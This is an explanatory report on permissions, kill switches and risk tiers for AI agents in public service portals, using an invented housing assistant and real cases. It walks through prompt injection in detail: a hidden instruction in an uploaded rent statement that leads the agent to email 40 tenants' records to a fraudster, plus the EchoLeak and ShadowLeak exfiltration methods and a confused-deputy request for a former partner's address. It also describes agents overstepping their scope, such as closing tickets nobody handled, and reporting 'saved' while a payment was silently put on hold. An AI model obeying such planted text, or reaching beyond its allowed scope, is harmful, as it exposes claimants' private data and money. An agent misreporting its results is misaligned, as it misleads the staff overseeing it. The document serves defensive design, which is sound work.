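# Tool permissions, kill switches and incident playbooks for AI agents in public service portals

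## What is an agentic assistant in a public service portal?

A public service portal is a website or app where people claim benefits, report changes in their circumstances and ask an authority for help. An agentic assistant is a program on such a portal that takes a request in ordinary language and does some of the work itself, such as looking up a record, filling in a form or sending a confirmation. It is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which produces text in response to text. It is usually called an "agent" for short, meaning a language model that plans steps and carries them out by calling software tools.

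A chatbot's wrong answer can cost somebody money, but only after a person acts on it, whereas an agent that misreads a request can change the record directly. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which advises federal departments, distinguishes agents from older generative AI in the same way: the older kind may describe what should be done, "but agentic AI can attempt to do it". The authority that runs an agent therefore has to decide which actions it may take and who checks them (its tool permissions). The authority also needs a kill switch, a mechanism outside the agent that stops its actions regardless of what the agent does, and an incident playbook, the written steps, roles and deadlines that staff follow when the agent causes harm or is itself harmed.

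### One request, step by step

Suppose a housing-support portal, where people on low incomes get help with their rent, has an agent called the housing assistant. This example is invented and does not represent an official standard. A woman signs in, writes that she moved to 14 Mill Lane on Monday, and asks the office to update her address and send her something in writing. A chatbot would only find and summarise the guidance on reporting a move.

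The portal's software gives the housing assistant's model a text containing the operator's standing instructions, the woman's message, and a list of the available tools with a description of each. The model responds with a tool call, which is one request by the agent to a piece of software, in this case "read the signed-in person's record". The model cannot open the database itself, and only produces text in a fixed format that names the tool and the values to put in. Ordinary software around the model runs the request and adds the result to the text the model was given.

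The model now has her old address, her case number and a verified email address, and it makes a second tool call to change the address on the case to 14 Mill Lane. The tool returns "saved". A third tool call sends the confirmation. On the fourth pass the model has no more calls to make, so it writes a short reply to the woman and the loop ends. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency describes this loop as a cycle of perceiving, reasoning and acting, in which the outcome of each action feeds the next decision.

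The model chose that sequence of three calls based on the wording of the woman's message, and might have chosen another if she had phrased it differently. An online form follows the same programmed steps in the same order every time. The agent's flexibility makes it useful for requests nobody foresaw, but also harder to test. The model only produces the tool calls, however. Ordinary software always handles them before they are executed, and an authority can add a check there.

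Agents differ in how much they do unprompted. The Government of Canada describes four levels of autonomy, using the example of scheduling a meeting. An assistive tool suggests times, and a person sends the invitations. A semi-autonomous tool drafts the invitation for approval. A highly autonomous system books the meeting on a single instruction, logs what it did and notifies the user. An adaptive system monitors people's calendars for changes and reschedules within set limits, passing exceptions to a person. The woman's change of address is at the third level, while an assistant that monitored tenancy registers and updated addresses without a request would be at the fourth.

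These levels measure an agent's independence, not the harm it can do. With a single instruction, an agent that changes bank details can do a lot of harm, while one that searches public web pages can do very little.

### Retrieval, office software and email

The simplest tools retrieve information without changing anything. One tool might search published guidance, while another requests records from a case database, usually through an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. Retrieval carries little risk if the tool returns only the signed-in person's file, but a tool that searches every file puts other people's details into the text the model works from, and those details can then appear in a later reply or email.

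Many of the case systems behind public portals are older than the portals, and some have no API. The standard workaround is robotic process automation (RPA), in which a script operates the software through its screens as a clerk would. To change an address, for example, an RPA bot logs in, opens the case, types in the address field and presses save. The bot follows its script without planning, so if an update moves the field or adds a pop-up window, it may halt or type into the wrong box.

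RPA comes in attended and unattended forms. A clerk starts an attended bot on their own computer, typically under their own login, and can watch it work. An unattended bot runs on a server, takes jobs from a queue at any hour, and signs in under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. A portal agent will generally need the unattended form because people report changes outside office hours. This creates two problems. The service account often has access to every case, because the bot must be able to serve any claimant. The old system's log also shows the same account name beside every change, no matter who requested it, unless someone has designed the setup to avoid this.

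When an agent drives an RPA bot, the agent chooses the action and the bot quickly carries it out. The bot receives a case number and a new value, and it cannot detect whether the request is a mistake.

Email is the tool that reaches people outside the authority. Some messages use a template, which is fixed wording with a few blanks that the software fills from the record. In free-text messages, the model writes new wording each time, and nobody has vetted it. The Digital Transformation Agency wants every task an agent performs to be observable, auditable and reversible, but an email to a landlord, whether templated or free text, cannot be reversed once it is sent. Where an action cannot be fully undone, the Government of Canada's guide recommends previews, human approval and clear ways to correct the result.

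A tool can also do much more than its name suggests. In one of the Canadian guide's illustrative cases, an agent was meant to draft replies and route enquiries. The ticketing system automatically marked tickets as resolved after certain reply or routing actions, so during a surge of work the agent began closing cases that nobody had dealt with. A list of approved tools will not reveal such side effects, so somebody has to check what the software behind each tool does when the tool runs.

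### Permissions, credentials and hostile text

Least privilege is an old rule of computer security that gives each person or program only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires them. The housing assistant needs access to only the woman's case to change her address. The Government of Canada applies the rule by recommending that agents be "read-only by default" and get permission to send or update only for the step that needs it. The rule is easy to break. For example, an unattended bot whose service account can open every case breaks it before the agent makes any calls.

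A credential is what a program presents to prove which account it is using, such as a password or a digital key. The receiving system checks the credential and then permits whatever the account is allowed to do, so anyone who obtains a copy can act as the account's owner. A short-lived credential, which expires within minutes or when the task ends, limits how long a stolen copy works. The Canadian guide also calls for clear agent IDs, so that staff can tell which agent did what. An agent identity here means an account that belongs to only one agent, unlike a service account that several programs share.

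Prompt injection is text in a document, email or web page that the agent takes for an instruction. It is harder to guard against because the operator's instructions, the citizen's message and the contents of an attached letter all reach the model as one sequence of text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which parts carry authority. For example, someone might upload a tenancy agreement that contains an instruction in white type, invisible on the page, to look up another tenant and include their details in the reply. The model may follow this instruction, which a clerk would ignore or report.

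The Government of Canada advises treating outside text as data to analyse, never as instructions to follow. This is a sound aim for designers, but they can't rely on a model to do it every time. Permissions must therefore still restrict the agent when hidden text has misled the model. An injected instruction can achieve only what the agent's tools and accounts allow, which is more when the agent has several tools that work together.

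### What governments actually run

The British government has a chatbot and a separate project for an agent. The chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, answers questions using the guidance on GOV.UK, the government's main website, but does not take actions for users. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions in two public pilots. It has been available in the GOV.UK app since May 2026, and the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* describes it as a tool that gives answers drawn from official information. Its builders would like it to act as well. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) mentions experiments with simple transactions and names Ukraine's Diia.AI as the inspiration.

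The agent project is an assistant for jobseekers. Ministers first set out the idea in August 2025. They spoke of a prototype within six to twelve months and later versions that might update the address on a driving licence or register someone with a doctor, according to Workplace Journal's *AI agents set to coach young people into careers under Government trials*. In January 2026 the government chose the AI company Anthropic to help build and pilot it. Anthropic calls it an agentic system that goes beyond answering questions. It lists career advice, help with access to training, explanations of the support available and routing to the right service as its functions. The assistant also remembers earlier visits, and users control what it keeps and can opt out. In the published description, the assistant advises and directs people but does not change government records, and the address changes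 suggested in 2025 are not included.

Its status in late 2026 is unclear. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* said in January that the service would be entirely optional and that a pilot would begin later in the year. By 16 March the pilot was already running. The minister Ian Murray (2026) said in *Government Departments*, a written answer to Parliament, that it "will be concluding soon" and that an evaluation would follow to inform future development. In June the prime minister announced an AI tool for jobseekers at London Tech Week, according to HRreview's *‘Job centre in your pocket’ plan raises questions over role of AI*. In October the Department for Work and Pensions' *Free careers support now available through Jobcentres* mentioned "Work Hub", an AI work assistant that is part of a service still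 in development and, again, gives guidance, in this case on careers, job searches and applications. The department did not name Anthropic, and Work Hub may have grown out of the pilot or may be a separate project.

Ukraine has gone further with Diia.AI, the assistant for Diia, the state's app and web portal for official documents and services. The Ukrainian company Kitsoft built it on one of Google's Gemini models, according to the Atlantic Council's *The West can learn from Ukraine’s AI future vision beyond the battlefield*. Diia.AI appeared on the portal in autumn 2025 and generates income certificates there. A second version launched in the mobile app on 14 May 2026. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* lists its three functions as residence records for adults, residence records for children and the payment of traffic fines.

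24tv.ua's *ДіяAI меняет формат общения с государством*, a Ukrainian news report in Russian, describes how Diia.AI works. A user types that they need an extract, and the system produces it within minutes, showing its progress and then the file in the chat. For a fine, the assistant gives the date, the amount and a direct payment link, and a receipt follows. Some legally significant documents may also need the user's electronic signature. Diia.AI can therefore act, but within narrow limits. It issues people documents about themselves or their children, using data the state already holds, and according to the report the person still makes the payment. None of the listed functions edits a case file, changes where a benefit goes or writes to a third party.

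The usage figures all come from the ministry that runs the service. In *What every government can learn from Ukraine's AI-powered public services*, Ukraine's deputy minister of digital transformation, Valeriia Koval, reports 100,000 users in the first 24 hours and more than a million within a week. That must refer to the app, because by June 2026 the portal assistant had reached only a little over 350,000 people, with 2 million messages. EconoTimes, citing the ministry, reports that 3 million citizens used the app in its first month. These numbers are large for a service in open beta, but they measure take-up and don't show how often the agent produced the wrong document or what happened when it did.

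Official guidance already covers agents that do more than either of these systems. Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026, and six national cyber security agencies issued joint guidance on the subject in May. In June the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) added an addendum on agentic AI to Australia's technical standard for government AI, covering a system's life from design to safe shutdown. Canada's guide adds the principles of bounded autonomy and recoverability to the country's existing rules on generative AI. Bounded autonomy means tight and explicit limits on an agent's data, tools and permissions. Recoverability means that staff can pause or stop the agent and restore a stable state. The guide is also the most openly cautious of these documents about public-facing agents, advising that in many government contexts an agent is best kept to narrow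 internal work, with public servants making the final decisions.

### The housing assistant and its nine tools

The fictional housing assistant has wider powers than either the British or the Ukrainian system, going by their published descriptions. It talks to signed-in portal users, and its back end is an old case system that only an RPA bot can operate.

| Tool | How it works | What happens when it runs |
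|---|---|---|
| Search public guidance | Data retrieval | Returns pages that anyone can read |
| Read the signed-in person's record | Data retrieval | Returns that person's own case |
| Search all records | Data retrieval | Returns matching cases, whoever they belong to |
| Draft a letter | Text saved in the portal | Stores a draft that nobody else receives |
| Send a template confirmation | Email | Sends fixed wording to the person's verified address |
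| Send free text to a landlord | Email | Sends the model's own wording to someone outside the authority |
| Change an address | RPA bot | Overwrites the address on one case |
| Change bank details | RPA bot | Sends future payments to a different account |
| End a payment | RPA bot | Stops the housing support on one case |

A project could arrive at this list by connecting whatever already exists, though nobody would design it from scratch with safety in mind. Staff can search all records, so the agent gets the same search, and an earlier automation drive left RPA scripts for bank details and terminations.

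The last three tools look almost identical in the case system, where the same bot signs in under the same service account, opens a case, changes a field and saves. Their effects on the tenant are very different. Staff can correct a wrong address the same afternoon, provided no letter has gone out. If the bank account is wrong, the rent may go to a stranger, and an ended payment can put a household into arrears before anyone in the office notices. Knowing that a tool is "an RPA action" is therefore little help in deciding how much freedom to give the agent with it, so the nine tools need sorting by what they can do to people.

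## What can go wrong when one agent can read records, run office software and send email?

Reviewing the housing assistant's nine tools one at a time would miss some risks, because one tool can supply what another needs to do harm. Searching all records exposes nothing to outsiders if the results stay in the office, and emailing a landlord discloses little if the agent can't see other tenants' records. An agent with both tools can look up a stranger's file and send it to an outsider in two calls. Nine tools form 36 pairs and 84 sets of three, and a team that approves tools individually reviews none of these combinations.

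Some dangerous pairs look harmless. Changing an address sends nothing by itself, and the office posts decision letters only to the address on the case. But if someone gets the agent to enter a false address, whoever lives there will receive the next letter, which contains the claimant's name, income and payments. The RPA bot can therefore be used to send data out of the office, although nobody would have listed it as a communication tool.

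### Hidden text, private records and a way out

Suppose a tenant needs to prove what rent he pays, and a fraudster posing as his letting agent emails him a rent statement to pass on to the housing office. The fraudster has added a paragraph in white type at the foot of the page, instructing any AI system that processes the file to find every tenant in the same street and send their names, phone numbers and payment details to the landlord's email address on the statement. That address belongs to the fraudster. The tenant, unaware of this, uploads the file.

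The portal's software extracts the text of the tenant's rent statement, including the white type, and adds it to the model's input. The model calls the search tool, which returns 40 cases, then calls the email tool with all 40 in the message. Finally, it writes a polite note thanking the tenant for his statement. The agent routinely makes both kinds of call, so neither would look unusual in a log, and the tenant sees only the note.

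This theft depends on the hidden text, access to other people's files and the ability to send email. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a means of communicating externally. He counts web requests, images loaded from a web address and links for the user to click as external communication. If the portal's chat window loads images from the web, removing the housing assistant's email tools would still leave an attacker a way to send data out.

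Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025), which credits Willison, turns the condition into a design rule. It allows an agent at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check. A person or separate system should therefore check the actions of any portal agent that has untrusted input, private data and an outbound channel.

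Meta's version also covers changes of state, which matters for an agent with an RPA bot. Willison's condition concerns data theft, but an attacker can also use hidden text to get the bank details on a case changed and steal the rent, without the agent sending an email. The housing assistant has all three of Meta's properties whenever it handles an upload.

Giving up one property has drawbacks. Clerks have to read uploads if the assistant doesn't, and an assistant that can't see records is of little use to someone asking about their own claim. Restricting what it can send or change is probably the least disruptive choice for a portal, since most claimants need only a confirmation sent to their own address. Meta warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it. It also warns that the rule does not protect against ordinary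 agent mistakes or excessive privileges.

The Government of Canada's guide has a similar teaching case, in which a monitoring agent scans documents, follows instructions embedded in one of them and exposes sensitive information. In the guide's corrected version, the agent has read-only access and a short list of actions, such as adding a tag or routing a document for review, and external sharing is off by default. The software also reduces inputs to plain text, without links, scripts or macros. Having no way to share would have stopped the rent statement, but converting it to plain text would not, because white type is still text after the conversion.

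### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security found that this kind of attack worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Copilot can draw on a user's email and an organisation's files, and the flaw, which the firm named EchoLeak, made it leak them. An outsider sent the user an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions, and the user did not have to click on anything. Copilot took in the message along with the user's other mail and gathered internal data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Copilot then encoded the data into a request that the attacker could observe.

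Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The repair took about five months. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported that Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and had finished by the time Aim published in June. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. The vulnerability has been demonstrated, but Microsoft reported no known attack on customers, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, lists exploitation as "none".

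The repair closed this route, but Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that the underlying flaw is in how agents handle trusted and untrusted data together, and that a lasting fix would need a redesign. Microsoft has since fixed another information leak in the same product. Its brief notice, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, doesn't establish that hidden text in an email was the cause.

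A related attack, ShadowLeak, worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden text in an email led the agent to search the inbox and then visit a web address containing what it had found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that monitoring on the user's own computer could miss the request because it came from the provider's servers. A housing office that rents its agent as a cloud service would have the same gap in its monitoring unless the supplier passed on its logs. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and the provider fixed it in early August. Again, there was no evidence of a public campaign against victims.

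### How often injection succeeds

Meta calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of language models, and Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025 in which it caused products, from ChatGPT to Slack, to leak data. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which the data left. The list shows that the weakness is common across products, but neither source reports how often hidden instructions succeed, and the list can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody counted the failed attempts.

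Any success rate also depends on the model, the tools, the attack texts and the number of tries allowed. Willison scorns products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. Some arithmetic supports him. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. At 1% per attempt, it is still about 18%. Real attempts are not independent. A filter that stops one text will probably stop a near copy, but an attacker can learn from each failure and reword. A public portal has to accept uploads from a very large number of people, so attempts are easy to make.

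Laboratory tests are moving closer to office work. For example, *AgentRedBench* (2026) is a benchmark for red-teaming, or simulating attacks on, agents connected to online business software. But a housing office's exposure also depends on its own case system, its RPA scripts and whatever its service account can open. An attack success rate measured elsewhere therefore does not show whether the portal is safe or whether an injected instruction could reach anything valuable there. The office has to test its own setup, and the Government of Canada advises doing so with worst-case inputs, including adversarial content, before expanding an agent's use.

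### The confused deputy

An attacker may be able to get private information simply by asking the agent for it, without any hidden text. Suppose a man signs in to the portal under his own name and tells the housing assistant that he is helping his former partner with her claim. He gives her case number and asks for her new address. The portal's ordinary web pages would not show it to him, because his login opens only his own case. But the assistant can search all records, so it looks up her case and tells him where she lives.

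Security specialists call this a confused deputy, a program with wide permissions that acts on behalf of someone with fewer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written with five other cyber security agencies, gives the example of an agent that installs software patches across an organisation. A malicious insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has permission to delete logs and nothing checks whether the insider does too.

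Prompt injection and the confused deputy often occur together, but they need different remedies. A perfect filter for hidden text would not have protected the former partner, because the man typed his request openly in the box provided. The failure occurred because the agent's access to records did not depend on who was asking. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it may take there, so security teams must also verify on whose behalf it acts. The housing office's old case system checks only the service account's password, which is valid for every case.

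The confusion also makes the logs misleading. If the man had asked for a change to her case, the log would show the usual service account making an ordinary update. In another scenario, from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's access to modify contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions, which delays detection.

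The six agencies conclude that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out most of what the housing assistant does, since even reading one person's claim involves sensitive data. The advice covers critical infrastructure and defence as well as public administration, so an authority might reasonably decide that showing people their own record is acceptable, but an agent that can search everyone's records would be much harder to defend.

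### What the RPA bot inherits

Broad access usually predates the agent. A clerk can see many case records because the job covers many claimants and the office relies on the clerk's training and judgement. When a project automates the clerk's work, it is easiest to give the bot the same access, or a shared account with even more. *Are you securing your digital workforce* (2021), from the US General Services Administration (GSA), describes federal agencies that assign bots "system or group accounts with excessive privileges". One reason, according to GSA's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook*, is that some project teams can't get an individual user account for a bot, or have no authority to request one. Neither source gives the number of agencies that do this.

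GSA's RPA programme shows how little an organisation may know about its bots. In November 2023 GSA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found no good evidence for GSA's claim that the programme saved more than 240,000 work hours a year. The office's second audit, *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (August 2024), examined security. GSA had 119 active bots and 24 retired ones at the end of 2022. Its policy required automatic monitoring that would raise an alert when a bot read or moved more data than authorised, but the programme never built it. The policy also required the staff who ran the bots to review the activity logs every week, but they had no access to them. The programme also did not carry out the required annual reviews of each bot. In February 2023 GSA removed all three requirements from the policy.

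The auditors then examined the security plans of 16 systems used by a sample of 20 bots. None of the plans described bot access as the policy required, and seven did not mention bots at all. GSA also failed to remove access within 14 days for 55 of the 56 staff assigned to run bots that were later retired. Seven people kept access for almost ten months to a bot that had handled personal data. GSA objected that its 14-day rule covered only notifying the account managers, but conceded that its practice should improve.

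GSA accepted all seven recommendations but has been slow to carry them out. GSA's *Administrator's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026) shows four still open on 31 March 2026, with the deadline moved from July 2025 to the end of August 2026. The open items are the assessment of the monitoring rules, the means of enforcing them and two reviews of system security plans. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) lists the same four. GSA has done better on the earlier audit. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) concluded in June that GSA had done what was necessary about measuring savings.

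These bots followed fixed scripts without a language model, and the auditors chose their sample by judgement. They found evidence of weak control but did not report that a bot had damaged any records. The audit still matters for a portal because an agent connected to such bots can reach whatever they can, and an authority whose security plans omit the bots doesn't know what the agent can reach.

### Effects that no tool description mentions

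Suppose that saving a new address in the housing office's old case system also puts the next payment on hold until a clerk confirms the new rent. A clerk who sees the on-screen warning knows to confirm the rent straight away. The RPA script presses "continue" because otherwise it would never finish, and the tool returns "saved" to the agent. The agent then tells the woman who moved to Mill Lane that her address is up to date, and she finds out about the hold when the payment doesn't arrive.

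In a Government of Canada teaching case, a triage agent's replies and routing actions caused a ticketing system to close tickets. The government names no department and gives no date or figures. In the recommended setup, the agent can only draft, and cannot send final replies or change a ticket's status. If it triggers a closure, it pauses automatically and alerts the team. Staff have a one-click stop button and a reopening procedure that they tested before launch.

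In that version, a surge of work still leads the agent to trigger closures. The "draft only" setting does not prevent them, presumably because the ticketing system still changes the status by itself. The clients are protected because an alert lets staff notice at once and reopen the affected tickets, a repair they have rehearsed.

### One misreading, two hundred cases

The last kind of failure can happen without an attacker or strange software. Suppose a housing association has to empty a block of 200 flats for repairs, and in October it sends every household a letter giving a temporary address "from 1 December". The tenants upload the letters to the portal, where the housing assistant mistakes the temporary addresses for current ones and changes 200 cases over a weekend. For the next six weeks the office posts letters, including requests for information with a deadline, to flats where the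 tenants do not yet live.

A clerk could misread the first letter in the same way, but by the tenth, the clerk or a colleague would probably have wondered why so many people were moving at once. The agent handles each conversation separately, so it does not notice the pattern. Its errors are also correlated, meaning that the same wording tends to produce the same mistake, whereas ten tired clerks would make different ones. An accuracy figure can hide this, because an agent that is right in 99 of 100 test cases may be wrong in all 200 from one block.

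How much damage a fast bot can do depends on the controls around it, which were the subject of a dispute in the GSA audit. The GSA Office of Inspector General wrote that a bot could delete or overwrite thousands of records before anyone noticed. GSA replied that its controls made it "technically impossible" for a bot to delete thousands of records in error before staff noticed. The auditors answered that they had described a general risk, not an audit finding, and cited a 2020 guide for federal RPA programmes, which warns that one automation can process batches of tens of thousands of transactions. Neither side pointed to an actual mass deletion. In the housing office, a limit on changes per hour would have stopped the weekend's run after a few cases.

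Email can help expose the error or make it worse. If the agent sends each household a fixed confirmation of the new address, some tenants will notice the mistake and call the office on Monday. If it also writes its own emails telling 200 landlords that their tenants have left, some landlords may start looking for new tenants.

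## How can an agent's actions be sorted into risk tiers?

A risk tier is a group of actions that must pass the same checks. The housing assistant has five tiers, from Tier 0 (reading public information) to Tier 4 (actions the agent may never take). Staff set the tiers in advance, and software outside the model applies them to each tool call.

### Six criteria

Severity means how badly a wrong action could hurt the person it affects. The inconvenience to the office is a poor measure of severity. A clerk can fix a wrong address in two minutes, but a tenant may lose her claim if the error kept a letter with a deadline from reaching her.

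Reversibility can be hard to judge, because a change that staff can easily undo may already have triggered other actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital industry regulator IMDA, notes that changes are hard to reverse when they trigger later obligations, such as a contract or a sale. In the housing office, staff can restore bank details without harm only until the next payment run. It helps to record such a deadline in hours, because somebody has to notice the mistake before then.

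The sensitivity of data matters even when the agent only reads it, because a tenant's address can't be taken back once a stranger has seen it. IMDA adds that the risk grows if the agent has a lasting memory and can carry personal data from one session to the next. Effects outside the agency are also hard to undo, because correcting the agency's records doesn't change what a landlord already believes.

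The number of cases and the exposure to untrusted input vary from call to call. An address change is riskier as the 200th of the weekend than as the first, and riskier when the new address came from an uploaded letter than when the tenant typed it herself.

If a project team scores each criterion from 1 to 5, it is safer to set the tier by the worst score for severity, reversibility, data or outside reach than by the average of all the scores. The number of cases and untrusted input can then raise the tier but never lower it. Suppose ending one household's payment scores 5 for severity, 3 for reversibility, 2 for data, 1 for outside reach, 1 for number of cases and 2 for untrusted input. The average is 2.3, which is low for an action that could cause someone to lose their home.

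### How the published schemes sort

Singapore's framework has the longest list of criteria. It treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood and lists five factors for each. Access to external systems appears under both, because an agent can leak data to an outside system or pick up hostile text from one. The framework sets no weights or tiers of its own, but it includes a worked example from Dayos, a company that replaced its IT helpdesk software with an agent.

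Dayos scored every type of helpdesk ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets alone, including password resets and access requests, with a sample audited every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent does not touch the last 10%, which includes changes to security and permissions. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year on licences but gives no error rate. The lowest-risk class also looks too broad, because access requests may not be "fully reversible". A company can withdraw access it granted by mistake, but it can't undo what the person read in the meantime.

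The Government of Canada labels the agent, for example as "draft only" or "read only", and wants users to see the label along with a short list of what the agent can and can't do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies ask organisations to classify individual actions. The Western Australian Government's *ADR 011* (2026) sets three tiers for AI use cases across the state's agencies. In New South Wales, Digital NSW's non-mandatory *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) asks the agent's owner to draw up three lists.

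| Scheme | What it sorts | Criteria | What the class decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Use cases | Five impact factors and five likelihood factors | Whether an agent suits the task, and within what limits |
| Government of Canada | Whole agents, then single steps | Whether the step changes anything, its impact, its reversibility | A visible label, and a review step for most changes |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Actions | Impact, likelihood, reversibility | Safeguards in proportion, with human approval for high impact |
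| WA Government | Use cases, then actions | Data, consequence, autonomy and privilege, whether effects are detectable and reversible | Low, Moderate or High governance |
| Digital NSW | Actions | Left to the owner | Agent may do it, human must approve it, or humans only |

The schemes agree most on reversibility and differ on likelihood. Singapore and the six agencies include likelihood, while Canada's test for a review step uses expected impact and reversibility. Likelihood is a fair measure for honest mistakes, but an attacker who finds a wording that works will reuse it, so a failure that testers saw once in 1,000 tries may then happen every day. The housing assistant's scheme therefore ignores likelihood when assigning an action to a tier, and uses it only to decide when the agent may start taking that action unsupervised.

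Singapore and Western Australia both treat autonomy as a factor that raises risk. This is reasonable when a committee is judging a whole project, but it is circular for a single action, because the tier determines how much autonomy the agent gets. Dayos instead scored the ticket first and used the score to set the agent's autonomy.

They also differ on whether any action should be off limits to agents even with approval. Digital NSW has a "human-only" list. WA Government prohibits high-impact actions by default but allows them with prior human approval, and it would let an agent delete audit records with a separate approval. The six agencies would quarantine a request to delete logs until a human has reviewed it. The housing assistant's Tier 4 is stricter because no approval can permit those actions. The office loses little by this, because staff who have good reason to delete a log can do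 it themselves, and it means a tired member of staff can't approve the agent's request without checking it.

### Placing the nine tools

The table below applies the criteria to the invented housing assistant. It is an illustration, and another office could defend different placements.

| Tool | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search public guidance | 0 | Anyone can read these pages, and nothing changes |
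| Read the signed-in person's record | 1 | The data is personal but goes only to the person it concerns |
| Draft a letter | 1 | Nobody else receives the draft |
| Change an address | 2 | It alters one field on one case, and staff can restore it until the next letter goes out |
| Send a template confirmation | 2 | The wording is fixed and the address is verified |
| Send free text to a landlord | 3 | An outsider receives wording that nobody has vetted |
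| Change bank details | 3 | Rent may go to a stranger, and the office may not get it back |
| End a payment | 4 | A household may fall into arrears, and the step amounts to a decision about entitlement |
| Search all records | 4 | It exposes other people's data, and no claimant's own request needs it |

The "search all records" tool is riskier than its read-only access suggests, and its tier is the one most likely to surprise a project team. A tenant asking about her own claim never needs it, and staff cannot take back a stranger's details once they are in a reply. A scheme that separated only reading from writing would still put the tool near the bottom. An advice worker helping a tenant does need someone else's file, but the portal can check the authorisation and open only that case.

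The table puts ending a payment in a stricter tier than changing bank details. Reversibility alone would suggest the opposite order, because staff can restart a payment they stopped in error, while stolen rent may be gone for good. But a human check is more useful for bank details. Changing a bank account is a common and legitimate request, and a clerk who compares the new account with the tenant's evidence can catch most problems. Ending a payment requires somebody to weigh the facts of a household's case, and a clerk who has done that may as well end the payment too. Some legal systems also restrict automated decisions of this kind.

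The address change belongs in Tier 3 rather than Tier 2 if saving a new address still puts the next payment on hold, as in the old case system described earlier. The action then also stops the rent, so it belongs in Tier 3 until somebody repairs the script. A false address could also divert the next decision letter to a fraudster. To guard against this, the office could send a notice to the email address already on file and hold the post for two working days, so that the tenant can object before the change does any harm.

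### Why the tool's name is not enough

Each tool call carries parameters, which are values the model fills in. The housing office's RPA bot might appear to the agent as a single tool called "update case", with three parameters: a case number, the name of a field and the new value. That tool can't be assigned to a single tier because the risk depends on the parameters. Changing the address is a Tier 2 action, changing the bank account is Tier 3, and setting the payment status to "ended" is Tier 4.

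The other two parameters also matter. An address change on any case other than the signed-in person's own belongs in Tier 4, even if the new address is harmless. If the new address is outside the authority's area, a clerk should review the change first, because the tenant may no longer qualify for support there. A clerk should also first review a change to an address that already appears on a dozen unrelated cases. IMDA recommends human approval for this kind of outlier, and gives the example of an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.

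IMDA's framework describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, which lets a developer approve a command once and then stops asking about it. A developer might approve a command that fetches a page of documentation. If a later command begins the same way but also writes a file to the computer, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. A permission that applied to fetching web pages in general would have allowed both commands.

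The office can make its job easier by splitting "update case" into separate tools that each update one fixed field, and giving the agent only the tools it needs. The case number and the new value would still need checking on every call.

### Sequences and volume

A signed-in user might ask the housing assistant to change an address, then ask ten minutes later to change bank details. Both requests are ordinary, and people who move sometimes change banks, but a thief with a stolen password would make the same two requests to redirect the rent and the letters about it to himself. The address change is Tier 2 and the bank change is Tier 3, but when they come together the agent should make neither change and pass both to a member of staff, who can phone the tenant on a number recorded before that day. The tier of a sequence depends on what the user would control at the end of it, and is never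 lower than the tier of its riskiest step.

Checking all 84 sets of three tools by hand would be tedious, and most of the sets are harmless. IMDA suggests taint tracing, in which the team marks every place where untrusted data enters and follows it through the system. In the housing assistant, untrusted data enters in two places, the chat box and the uploads. Data can leave or be changed in six ways, through the reply on screen, the two email tools and the three RPA actions. That makes twelve routes, which a team could examine in an afternoon. Taint tracing finds routes an attacker could use, but it will not reveal a chain of honest mistakes.

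Accidental errors add up over a chain of steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes ten steps without error only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Later steps may also enlarge an early error. IMDA gives the example of an invented stock figure that leads a supply-chain agent to order far too much or too little. In the housing office, a misread moving date could lead to a wrong address, then a misdirected letter and a missed deadline.

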